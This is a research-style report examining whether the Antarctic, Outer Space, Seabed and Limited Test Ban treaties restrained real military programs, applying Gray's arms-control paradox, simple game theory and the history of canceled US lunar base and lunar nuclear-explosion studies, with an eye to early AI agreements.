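# Whether Cold War treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed restrained real military programs

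## The treaties and the question

The United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, to keep military bases off the Moon and nuclear weapons out of orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor in the Seabed Treaty of 1971. Each is a domain-closing treaty, an agreement that bars some or all military activity from a place before states establish forces there. A related agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, ended its parties' nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

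People disagree about whether the Cold War treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed stopped arms races before they began or banned only what no government meant to build. The dispute matters today because anyone who proposes an early agreement to limit artificial intelligence has to say whether it would restrain its signatories or only record what they had already decided.

### What each treaty forbids

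Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on December 1, 1959, and it entered into force on June 23, 1961. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), as published by the United Nations, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. The parties may not build military bases or fortifications there, hold maneuvers or test weapons of any kind, and a separate article bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. They may still send military personnel and equipment for scientific research or other peaceful work. The rules cover everything south of 60 degrees south latitude, including ice shelves, but do not change states' rights on the high seas. Observers from the participating governments may go anywhere in the area at any time.

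The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it does not bar military forces from any region. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on August 5, 1963, and it entered into force on October 10. Underground tests remained legal as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory. Fallout was the public's main worry. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes eight years of negotiation under steady pressure from people who feared contamination and genetic damage.

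Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty on January 27, 1967, and it entered into force on October 10. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1960 that they extend the Antarctic principles to space, and the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* traces some of the treaty's provisions to the Antarctic text. Article IV bars the parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. It also bars them from building military bases, testing any type of weapon or holding military maneuvers on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The article is therefore much stricter about the Moon than about orbit, where it bans only weapons of mass destruction. The treaty does not define that phrase, but it is usually understood to mean nuclear,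 chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

The Seabed Treaty opened for signature on February 11, 1971, and entered into force on May 18, 1972. Its parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The ban also covers launching installations and any other structure specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Seabed Treaty Text*. It does not apply to a coastal state inside its own 12-mile zone, or to submarines, which carry their missiles through the water.

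### Why the test ban belongs in the comparison

The Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped both superpowers from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which they had been doing often. In 1962 the United States carried out 39 atmospheric tests (including one that was actually under water) and the Soviet Union 78. From 1964 onward neither carried out any. These counts come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which takes them from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

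The United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing underground after their atmospheric tests ended. The Soviet Union ran one underground test in 1962, 9 in 1964 and 19 in 1969. The United States ran 45 in 1964. Both countries still wanted to test, as one would expect if the treaty, rather than a loss of interest, had ended the atmospheric tests. But the treaty only restricted where they tested.

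The same table shows no Soviet tests in 1963, even in the seven months before the signing, so the treaty cannot have caused the Soviet halt on its own. It may explain why the halt lasted. An earlier moratorium, without a treaty, held from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series of 58 atmospheric explosions by the end of that year. There was no such resumption after 1963. France and China, which never joined the treaty, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. For that reason, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* credits the treaty with ending most atmospheric tests, but not all.

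No comparable data series exists for the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed. There were no missile bases on the moon before the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, so their number could not fall afterward.

### Missiles, orbits and explosions in space

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket, usually launched from land, that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Its engines burn for a few minutes, then the warhead coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, and falls on its target. A submarine-launched ballistic missile works the same way, but its launcher is hidden at sea. If an enemy destroyed every missile on land, the submarines could still retaliate, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. The Union of International Associations, which compiles an encyclopedia of world problems, counted more than 100 submarines carrying over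 1,000 such missiles by the 1980s. Anyone who proposed a bomb in orbit or a missile on the ocean floor had to show that it would do something these weapons did not already do.

An object's speed, much more than its height, determines whether it is in orbit or only passing through space. To stay in orbit, it must travel sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Gallagher and Steinbruner explain in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* that this takes nearly 8 kilometers per second beyond the motion an object already has on the ground. Once in orbit, it can stay there indefinitely with small corrections. A ballistic missile does not reach that speed, but it can climb very high. By Gallagher and Steinbruner's rule of thumb, a missile with a maximum range R could instead loft its payload to an altitude of about R/2. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers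 could therefore reach some 5,000 kilometers, more than ten times the altitude of the International Space Station, and would still come down. A teaching presentation from the Secure World Foundation (2009) describes a ballistic path as an orbit whose lowest point lies inside the Earth.

The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space, but the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves states free to launch ballistic missiles through space, including those with nuclear warheads. The treaty therefore did not restrict the missiles on which both superpowers relied. It clearly forbids bombardment satellites, which carry nuclear weapons in orbit until ordered from the ground to release them onto a target. The fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) falls between the two because it is a missile that enters a low orbit but brings its warhead down before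 completing one circuit.

A nuclear weapon can also threaten satellites directly. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* that most of a weapon's energy leaves it as X-rays. Near the ground, the surrounding air absorbs these within a few meters, which produces the fireball, the shock wave and the heat. At the altitude of satellites, there is too little air for a blast to form, so X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons fly outward unimpeded and strike every satellite in line of sight. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the radiation from an explosion 400 kilometers up with a yield of 110 kilotons or more would put up to about 20 percent of the satellites in low Earth orbit at risk. A larger bomb would give those same satellites a heavier dose but reach no others, because the Earth shields the rest.

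The slower damage comes from electrons, which the explosion and its radioactive debris release in great numbers. Because the electrons are charged, the Earth's magnetic field traps them. They bounce between north and south along the field lines at nearly the speed of light while drifting eastward, and over some hours they spread from a narrow tube into a shell around the planet. Any satellite whose orbit crosses the shell absorbs a dose of radiation on every pass, for months and possibly years, so launching replacements straight away would be of limited use. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives the example of a new satellite built to last two years that might survive only a couple of months.

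High-altitude nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union created artificial radiation belts that did major damage to several satellites, as Gombosi, Baker and colleagues (2016) recount in *Anthropogenic Space Weather*. A nuclear anti-satellite weapon, whether launched from the ground or stationed in orbit, would produce the same effects deliberately. Its main drawback is that the trapped electrons can damage the attacker's own satellites as well as the enemy's.

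### Restraint, codified disinterest and lock-in

In this report, a treaty restrains a state if it leads the state to give up, alter or delay something it would otherwise have done. The official American history of the Antarctic Treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, rests on the idea that keeping weapons out of a place is easier than removing them once they have arrived. President Nixon expressed the same idea in 1969, when he said in a message quoted in FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* that a seabed agreement would, like those on Antarctica and space, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

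Codified disinterest is a ban on something its parties had already decided, for other reasons, not to do. The official record also shows signs of this. According to the U.S. Department of State, Ambassador Adlai Stevenson had stated that the United States had no intention of putting weapons of mass destruction in space before the United Nations called on states in October 1963 to keep them out, more than three years before the Outer Space Treaty. Stevenson was a diplomat speaking in public while an agreement was in prospect, so his statement is weaker evidence than an internal planning paper would be, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 1967 treaty made the Pentagon give up a project it valued. Time's report on the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, *Disarming the Penguins*, similarly attributed the quick agreement to the fact that neither superpower claimed any territory there.

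Between them lies lock-in, the effect of a ban that requires a government to give up nothing when it signs but makes it harder to change its mind later. The difficulty is only partly legal. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's written notice. It can leave the Seabed Treaty on three months' notice if it explains what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It can leave the Antarctic Treaty only after an amendment has failed or gone unratified. Because the space and seabed treaties are legally easy to leave, any lock-in there must come mostly from the political consequences of withdrawing in public, which are the reaction of allies, the encouragement to rivals and the argument at home.

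All three readings are compatible with perfect compliance. Suppose two tenants sign leases that forbid dogs, and ten years later the landlord inspects both apartments and finds no dog in either. One tenant is allergic and would never have kept a dog. The other had already paid a deposit to a breeder and gave up the puppy to get the apartment. The clause changed only the second tenant's behavior, but the inspection reports would be identical. Now suppose the first tenant's allergy clears up in the sixth year and that tenant's children start asking for a puppy. The clause made no difference at signing but now restrains the tenant, which is lock-in. The landlord could distinguish these cases only by learning about the deposit, the allergy and the children's request, none of which would turn up in an inspection.

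The treaties have produced many inspection reports. American inspectors who visited eight Antarctic sites in February 1995 saw no armaments or military activities, according to an account reproduced by FAS. The parties to the Seabed Treaty met in Geneva in 1977 to review its first five years and concluded that the period had demonstrated the treaty's effectiveness. Five years without a known missile on the ocean floor are evidence of compliance, but they are evidence of effectiveness only if someone would otherwise have put one there.

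No archive directly records what a government would have done without a treaty, so the evidence has to be indirect. Skeptics of arms control have long argued that governments ban only weapons nobody wants, and their argument yields five tests for each case: timing, demand, the burden of compliance, exemptions and later conduct. The report first applies these tests to planning documents, especially American studies of Moon bases, bombs in orbit and missiles on the ocean floor, because a treaty cannot have stopped a project that its sponsors cancelled years earlier. It then examines what governments did carry out: nuclear tests in space, anti-satellite weapons, the orbital missile that the Soviet Union deployed and the military presence in Antarctica. The activities that negotiators took care to keep legal show what they valued, and Russia's reported work on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon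 tests whether the space ban still binds once a party may want what it forbids. Historians' judgments and comparisons with many other agreements then provide a check on conclusions drawn from so few cases, before anyone applies them to AI. The American record is much fuller than the Soviet one, so a finding that Washington gave up nothing will usually be better supported than the same finding about Moscow.

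## The claim that arms control bans only what nobody wants

The best-known case that arms control cannot restrain the states that most need restraining is *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) by Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote about nuclear weapons for decades. According to the book's description in the catalogue LibraryCat, Gray concludes that arms control has never worked because it never can.

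### Gray's paradox

Gray called his argument the Arms Control Paradox. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. States arm because they are in political conflict. Their weapons result from the hostility and do not create it.
2. The more hostile two states are, the more they need limits on their weapons, and the less willing each becomes to give up anything that might help it against the other.
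3. Friendly states could agree on limits easily, but they do not fear each other's weapons and so gain nothing by it.
4. Arms control is therefore out of reach where it would matter and available only where it would not.

Dodge (2026) quotes Gray's claim that arms control able to solve a state's security problems "is either impossible or unimportant." She defends his view with three more decades of examples in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper the National Institute for Public Policy published that August.

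In *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms*, a 1993 Foreign Policy Research Institute article, Gray used an example from the late Roman Empire to show that hostility comes before weapons. In 455 the Eastern emperor Marcian banned the export of weapons to the barbarians. Gray supposed that the Huns found this inconvenient, and he thought modern controls on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles were only as inconvenient for a government that wanted such weapons. The parallel fits the treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed poorly, because Marcian was trying to keep weapons from other people, whereas the superpowers were promising not to deploy their own. Gray also concedes something by calling the controls inconvenient, since inconvenience sometimes changes decisions.

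The premise that friendly states do not need arms control with each other is easy to accept. Trachtenberg (2025) points out in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms control agreement with Britain or France.

The argument rests mostly on Dodge's premise that states hostile to the United States will not accept real limits on weapons that serve their main goals. Events after the Cold War seem to support her. Eric Edelman, in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a defense research institute in Washington, describes how easily the United States and Russia reached agreements once their antagonism had faded. In 2002 they quickly negotiated a treaty that committed each to cut its warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Relations declined steeply after 2003, and several of the agreements broke down over the following years. Gray would have expected this, but so would Perkovich,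 who argues in *No Losers* that arms limits and good political relations strengthen each other. The pattern alone cannot show which of them is right.

The treaties of 1959, 1967 and 1971 are harder for Gray to explain, because the superpowers signed them as enemies. On his premises, either the bans covered nothing that mattered to the signatories or at least one of them meant to cheat. This reasoning becomes circular if a treaty counts as unimportant simply because enemies signed it, since no treaty could then count against the paradox. Gray needs a measure of importance that does not depend on who signed.

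A treaty can be "unimportant" in the sense that it leaves the balance of power unchanged, and still stop a government from doing something it wanted to do. Gray could fairly say that the Limited Test Ban Treaty solved neither superpower's security problem, but it banned tests that some people wanted. The popular version of Gray's claim, that governments ban only what they do not want, goes further than the conclusion Dodge quotes.

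### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the main theoretical reply in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), three decades before Gray's book. Michael Krepon lists their aims in *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Hostile states can share all three aims. Perkovich still uses their definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, which would exclude an agreement between the United States and France.

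Schelling argued in a 1960 essay, which the journal *Daedalus* reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), that a government might improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies. He was writing about surprise attack. If neither side can destroy the other's missiles by striking first, neither has much reason to fire in a panic. A general who cares only about his own country's safety can therefore want the enemy's missiles to be safe too.

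In the preface to a new edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar who had always known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed, until he read the book, that these were separate from the conflict. Gray makes a similar assumption in his second premise, where he treats more hostility as meaning less room for agreement.

President Johnson described a common interest of this kind in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on January 21, 1967, six days before the signing of the Outer Space Treaty. In the letter, which Perkovich quotes, Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defenses, as well as more offensive weapons to get through any Soviet defenses. He expected that if he gave in, Kosygin would feel compelled to do the same, and both countries would spend colossal sums without becoming safer.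 Johnson wanted negotiations and had good reason to sound reluctant, so the letter does not prove what he would have done. But it describes a race that each side would join only because it expected the other to.

### Three games

With game theory, we can state exactly when a treaty can matter. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to deploy a weapon in some empty place, such as orbit or the ocean floor, without knowing the other's choice. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives three such rankings, and in each case both rivals share the same ranking.

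| Outcome, from one state's point of view | No interest | Mutual fear | Real temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It deploys alone | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both deploy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It abstains and the rival deploys | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the game of no interest, the weapon is a waste of money. If the rival abstains, a state gets 4 for abstaining and 2 for deploying. If the rival deploys, the state gets 3 for abstaining and 1 for deploying, because letting the rival waste money alone is better than wasting money too. A state with these preferences abstains whatever it expects its rival to do, so a treaty does not change its behavior.

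Mutual fear is different because a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. The state prefers to abstain if the rival abstains (a payoff of 4 against 3), but to deploy if the rival deploys (2 against 1). Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that the rival will abstain. Abstaining is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so abstaining is better only if p is above one half. The state deploys at 40 percent confidence, when deploying is worth 2.4 and abstaining 2.2, but abstains at 60 percent, when the values are 2.6 and 2.8. A treaty that raises both sides' confidence from 40 to 60 percent prevents a race without changing what either side wants.

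The figure of one half assumes equal steps between ranks. If being the only one without the weapon would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, a state needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that its rival will abstain before it abstains itself. The treaty then has to provide much more assurance, and a signature may not be enough. Even a state that secretly plans to deploy would prefer an unarmed rival (3 against 2), so it has a reason to falsely promise restraint. Something else has to make the promise believable, such as inspectors who may go anywhere, or preparations for deployment so large that a rival would see them in time.

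In the game of real temptation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to have the weapon alone. Deploying is better if the rival abstains (4 against 3) and better if the rival deploys (2 against 1). Both therefore deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both abstained, so a bare promise to abstain fails. Now suppose the rival has a chance q of discovering cheating in time to deploy too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, which falls below 3 once q is above one half. A treaty can therefore work even between tempted rivals if they are likely enough to catch each other and respond.

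Gray's "unimportant" agreements are those that ban something neither side wants, and his "impossible" ones are those that each side is tempted to break and could break undetected. He leaves out the case in which each side fears that the other will arm, where an agreement is both possible and important.

Dodge would reply that hostile powers seldom act out of mutual fear, because they build weapons for goals of their own. She argues that before the First World War, Germany built its battle fleet to contest Britain's position at sea and kept negotiating mainly to gain time, so British restraint would not have slowed the buildup. She also quotes Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, who said of Soviet spending in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If the Soviet Union had armed only out of fear, it should have cut its forces when the United States did, so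 Brown's remark is evidence against reading the whole Cold War as mutual fear.

But battleships and long-range missiles were the weapons their owners valued most. The payoffs in these games depend on the weapon as well as on the rivals. Dodge's examples don't rule out the possibility that the Soviet Union wanted more missiles whatever the Americans did, but wanted a base on the Moon only if the Americans were going to build one.

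The two sides may also have ranked the outcomes differently. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that governments often negotiate for advantage, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength between the world wars. Trachtenberg similarly argues that Moscow signed the 1972 treaty on missile defenses to hold back American technology in an area where the Soviet Union was behind. In such a bargain, one government gives up something it wants while the other gives up very little. So even if a ban did not require Washington to give up anything it wanted, Moscow may still have done so.

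### Why fear looks like disinterest afterward

Suppose two pairs of rivals sign the same ban, one pair out of lack of interest in the weapons and the other out of fear, and the treaty works. All four states abstain, and because this is the outcome each prefers, none wants to cheat. Their diplomats can all sincerely make statements like Adlai Stevenson's about space. Twenty years later, a historian who finds no weapons and no attempt to build them might reasonably conclude that neither pair was ever interested in them.

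Two governments with no interest in a weapon would have acted differently from two that each feared the other having it only if they had expected the other side to deploy. They did not expect that, so the evidence has to come from what officials planned for or worried about. Disinterested officials would let a rival go ahead and waste its money. Frightened officials would ask intelligence agencies to watch for the first sign of a deployment and would want a design ready in case one came. A memorandum saying that the United States does not need the weapon *unless the Soviet Union builds it* is a sign of fear, though a quick reader could mistake it for disinterest.

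Such papers can also overstate a threat. An air force that wants a new weapon for its own reasons will often say that the enemy is about to build one, because this helps it get funding. Alarm expressed in private by people who had nothing to gain from it is better evidence than a service's budget request.

### How much of the paradox survives

Gray is right that signing a ban does little to restrain a government that badly wants to be the only one with a weapon, if nobody could catch or punish it. He may also be right about many bans that governments accepted without resistance. Researchers who compare large numbers of agreements face the same problem, which they call a selection effect, because states tend to sign agreements they already intend to keep.

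His argument fails when rivals fear each other. He could answer that hostility makes each side expect the worst of the other, so confidence is lowest when they most need it. That is true, and it explains why such agreements are hard to reach. But rivals need only enough confidence to reach an agreement, not friendship, and inspections or satellites can supply some of it. Krepon answers more broadly that deterrence alone would have been too dangerous and that treaties helped the superpowers avoid a war neither wanted. He may be right, but the absence of a superpower war is weak evidence for this, since deterrence could have produced the same result without treaties.

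Lock-in raises a different problem for Gray's argument, because a ban may become important only after governments sign it. Suppose a state has no interest in a weapon at signature but comes to want it years later, so that its ranking becomes that of real temptation. Suppose also that breaking the treaty carries a political penalty, k. At signature k makes no difference, because the state would abstain anyway. Later, if the rival abstains, deploying is worth 4 − k and abstaining is worth 3, so the treaty restrains the state if k is greater than 1. The same threshold applies if the rival deploys, because deploying is then worth 2 − k and abstaining is worth 1.

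Dodge provides some of the best evidence that lock-in exists. American military services, she writes, do not like to spend scarce money studying what they could do with prohibited weapons, and Congress is reluctant to fund even exploratory work that a treaty allows. She says that after the United States gave up its intermediate-range missiles at the end of the Cold War, it could not rebuild the industry behind them on a scale comparable to its adversaries'. She also blames the end of nuclear testing for a loss of skill in warhead design, although the Senate had rejected the treaty that would have made the halt permanent. Dodge wants more spending on nuclear forces and so has a reason to blame treaties for their condition. Even so, the claim that arms control bans only what nobody wants contradicts the claim that it has left the United States without weapons it needs.

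She answers the paradox by saying that treaties bind democracies, while authoritarian governments ignore them when they become inconvenient. This claim is narrower than Gray's and can be tested against evidence. If it is correct, the bans on bases, orbiting weapons and seabed missiles may have restrained Washington but not Moscow. The paradox therefore works better as a starting assumption than as a proof. When enemies quickly sign a ban and nobody in either government complains, lack of interest is the most likely explanation until someone finds evidence that either government wanted what was banned or feared it.

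### Five tests

The tests below look for that evidence. Each can point the wrong way, so they are most useful when several agree.

If a program ended before governments signed the treaty banning it, the obvious explanation is lack of interest, but officials often see a treaty coming. If they canceled an orbital weapon between the United Nations' appeal of 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty because a ban looked likely, they were responding to the expected treaty, and the dates alone would not show this. Dates can also make a treaty look more effective than it was, if a program was still officially open at the signing but had no staff or money left.

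One test of demand is whether an organization with money wanted the weapon. Military staffs commission studies on many subjects, so a drawing of a missile base on the Moon may not show that anyone wanted to build one. A service that puts the weapon in its budget and fights to keep it there is more serious. But when each side fears the other, a weapon may lack funding because the rival has not moved yet, and it could gain many backers within a week of a Soviet launch.

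One way to test the claim is to ask what the parties gave up to comply. They might have had to scrap hardware, abandon a plan or do a job in a more expensive way. Compensation is another clue. Perkovich writes that American military leaders usually want funding for other weapons before they will endorse an agreement. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained that the Nixon administration was using missile talks with Moscow to "sandbag" Congress into heavy new arms spending. If the services ask for nothing in return for a ban, they probably do not mind it much, although generals may also demand compensation for losing something they never valued. The harder problem is that disinterest, mutual fear and lock-in are all consistent with a treaty that required no sacrifice when it was signed.

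When a government gives up bases on the Moon but insists on an exemption for sending missiles through space, it shows that it cares more about the missiles. Other activities stay legal because nobody can verify a ban. Perkovich gives the example of nuclear systems with ranges under 500 kilometers. Attempts to limit them failed partly because inspectors could not reliably tell whether a fighter plane was carrying nuclear or conventional bombs. Careful exemptions can also suggest that governments took a treaty seriously, since diplomats who expected to ignore the rules would have less reason to argue over the exceptions.

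The most direct test is how a state behaved once it became interested in a banned weapon again, and a treaty from outside the three domains shows how this test works. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Edelman writes that Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested strongly about the treaty in 2005 and told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted such missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop the forbidden missiles while remaining a party, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty failed in the end, but Russia's violation shows that by then the ban covered something Russia wanted. Russia had also waited for some years and then cheated rather than withdraw openly, which suggests that it saw disadvantages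 in leaving.

The test gives no result if interest never returns. It can also miss the effect of a treaty that worked unusually well. If military planners stop thinking about a weapon because it is illegal, as Dodge says American planners do, historians will later find no revived program.

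## Canceled studies: military bases and a nuclear explosion on the Moon

A planning study can show that someone imagined a weapon and estimated its cost, but not that a government meant to build it. The Army Ballistic Missile Agency, which developed the Army's rockets, warned in a notice in *Lunar Exploration with Saturn-Boosted Systems* (1959) that issuing the report did not mean it had fully evaluated, tested and accepted the contents.

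Most of the evidence that the United States ever wanted military bases on the Moon comes from canceled studies. The Army and the Air Force both planned such bases between 1958 and 1961, and the Air Force also paid for a study of a nuclear explosion there. The most direct way to judge whether the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stopped any of these projects is to compare the dates they were canceled with the date of the treaty.

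### The Army's outpost

In March 1959 Lieutenant General Arthur Trudeau, the Army's chief of research and development, ordered a study of a permanent manned outpost on the Moon, which the Army named Project Horizon. He wanted the outpost to have a priority similar to that of the Manhattan Project. But he had no extra money even for the study, so he left the chief of ordnance to fund it from the existing ordnance budget. The Army finished the study in under three months. The U.S. Army's *Summary and Supporting Considerations* (1959), the first of its two volumes, calls it a limited feasibility study.

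The planners expected two men to land in April 1965 and a construction crew of nine to follow in July. The crew would bury metal tanks, each 20 feet long and 10 feet across, to serve as living quarters and laboratories, with nuclear reactors for power. By November 1966 the outpost would hold 12 men, about half of whom would spend much of their time maintaining it. Full operations would begin in December. The buildup would have required 61 launches of the Saturn I rocket and 88 of the larger Saturn II, or more than five launches a month. The planners put the total cost at $6 billion over eight and a half years, an average of less than 2 percent of the defense budget each year.

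The outpost was supposed to watch the Earth and space, relay communications, support science and exploration, and protect American interests on the Moon, by fighting there if necessary. Trudeau's staff said only that weapons aimed at the Earth might prove feasible and desirable.

Their military argument was that forces on the Moon would deter an attack, because an enemy who hoped to strike the United States without being hit back would have to destroy those forces too, and would find them very hard to reach. Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force had made the same case in a public speech in January 1958. The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit* quotes the speech. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to either fire at the Moon at least two days before it attacked the United States, which would give the attack away, or face retaliation from the Moon about 48 hours afterward.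 This would be a second-strike capability, like the one missile submarines provide.

The Army planners also feared that if Soviet forces arrived first, they could oppose American landings and perhaps claim the Moon or its most important areas. The planners admitted that the Moon's military significance was "a matter for conjecture at this time," so their case depended heavily on getting there before the Soviet Union. They may have overstated their fear, because the Army wanted a large share of the space program and had every reason to stress the Soviet threat.

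Intelligence analysts, who had less to gain from a lunar base, worried about a Soviet manned landing. Richelson (2014), in *Soldiers, Spies and the Moon*, describes a top-secret CIA estimate from April 1963. The analysts still thought the odds were better than even that the Soviet Union would try to beat the United States to the Moon, though they allowed that its aims might be more modest. The United States could answer a manned landing with one of its own and did not need a garrison to do so.

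Horizon ended well before spending approached that estimate. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, an official Army account, writes that after the first presentations officials ordered the Army to revise the report for a strictly civilian mission, because responsibility for space was passing to NASA, the new civilian agency. By March 25, 1960, the secretary of the Army had sent the report to the secretary of defense, who had passed it to NASA to use as it wished. Horizon never reached its next phase, a detailed development plan that the Army expected to take eight months and cost $5.4 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the price of the outpost.

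### The Air Force's base

The Air Force began its own study, SR-183, in 1958 and involved much more of the aerospace industry. Boeing alone produced at least 35 technical reports totaling 1,596 pages, according to The Space Review's *Boeing's early lunar base concept of 1959*. This volume of work does not necessarily show strong demand. Edwin Hartman, NASA's representative in southern California, wrote in his notes that the companies worked largely at their own expense and then recovered the money as overhead on other military contracts. He heard several of them present their ideas in March 1959 and found them all "a little fantastic."

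The contractors' findings undermined much of the case for a base. Republic Aviation calculated that a telescope on the Moon with a 75-to-100-centimeter mirror could make out features on the Earth about 300 meters across. The same mirror in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, would show roughly ten times as much detail. Douglas concluded that observers on the Moon could not see missile launches, but that an infrared telescope in geosynchronous orbit could. Boeing estimated that an observatory on an artificial satellite would be five to ten times cheaper than one on the Moon.

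Because observation looked much better from orbit, Republic thought a base for retaliation was the most promising use of the Moon, and Boeing and Douglas also saw value in one. The Air Force's summary of April 1960, which Richelson reproduces, scheduled the first lunar probes for November 1964 and an operating base for June 1969. The Air Force judged that it could safely wait three to four years before deciding which strategic weapons to put there, including a possible "Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System." But it wanted to begin work on the base immediately for "maximum military advantage," according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Even the decision on weapons would have come in 1963 or 1964, some three years before the treaty.

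In May 1961 the Air Force proposed another plan, LUNEX (short for Lunar Expedition), with a first landing and return in late 1967. Its planners argued that doing this before the Soviet Union would prove that the United States could win future competition in technology. The Space Review reports that the plan also included a base for about 20 people, at an estimated cost of $8 billion. On May 25 President Kennedy told Congress that the United States should land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He gave the job to NASA, which could win the prestige of a landing without building a military base.

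Historians are less certain how SR-183 ended, because they have found only a short summary of the study and few related papers. The Space Review considers Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, the most likely cause. His analysts compared weapons by cost and effectiveness, and they ended several very expensive and unnecessary Air Force projects. A lunar missile base would have compared badly with submarines, and the Navy had its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles by 1960. The Space Review also notes that the leading American writers on deterrence did not discuss missiles on the Moon, although they were preoccupied with protecting nuclear forces from a first strike.

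Other experts had rejected the idea in public. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, quotes Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, who asked why anyone would fire missiles from 240,000 miles away when no likely target was more than 5,000 miles from a missile base on Earth. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke argued that missiles from the Moon would be easier to detect and would give an enemy more time to prepare. These objections are stronger against a surprise attack than against retaliation, which could still deter an enemy even if it took two days to arrive. Clarke also argued that a base would be difficult to supply, which is harder for its supporters to answer. The comparison with Polaris is also harder to answer, because submarines could provide the same deterrent without 149 rocket launches.

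### A nuclear explosion for show

Project A119 was the Air Force's study of a nuclear explosion on or near the Moon. The physicist Leonard Reiffel led it at the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago, where the young astronomer Carl Sagan worked for him. According to the official abstract of the foundation's *A Study of Lunar Research Flights*, the military hoped to learn about the space environment, the detection of nuclear tests and the capability of weapons in space. The scientists studied what they might learn about the Moon's structure, surface and magnetic field. A large explosion would send shock waves through the Moon, and instruments could record them much as they record earthquakes. Boeing's engineers also suggested this method, with a bomb of 1 to 10 kilotons exploded on the opposite side of the Moon from a seismometer, to find out whether the Moon had a core.

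Reiffel told a newspaper in 2000, in remarks quoted by the magazine Nautilus, that the project was chiefly "a PR exercise" at a time when the United States was behind in the space race. The Air Force wanted a cloud large enough to see from Earth. Reiffel said the explosion was technically feasible, but he had warned the planners that it would destroy a pristine environment, which would be a huge loss to science.

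According to Reiffel's later account, which Richelson summarizes, the Air Force ended the project when its leaders decided that the risks outweighed the potential benefits. Reiffel was recalling other people's decision some forty years later. The date of that decision is unclear. An encyclopedia entry, *Project A119*, puts the cancellation in January 1959, but Reiffel's report is dated June 19, 1959, so he may have been writing up a project that the Air Force had already canceled.

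Arms control could have played some part in the cancellation, because a lunar explosion would have broken the test moratorium in force throughout 1959. The Air Force's leaders may have counted this among the risks, but Reiffel's explanation is too general to show whether they did. They cannot have been complying with a treaty, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which would have prohibited the explosion, was four years away.

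### What ended the plans

| Plan | Date of the study | What ended it | Time before the 1967 signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Horizon | June 1959 | Officials ordered a civilian version, which reached NASA by March 1960 | Almost 7 years |
| SR-183 | April 1960 | Probably cost and the choice of a civilian lunar program in May 1961 | About 5½ years |
| LUNEX | May 1961 | Kennedy's choice of a civilian landing in the same month | About 5½ years |
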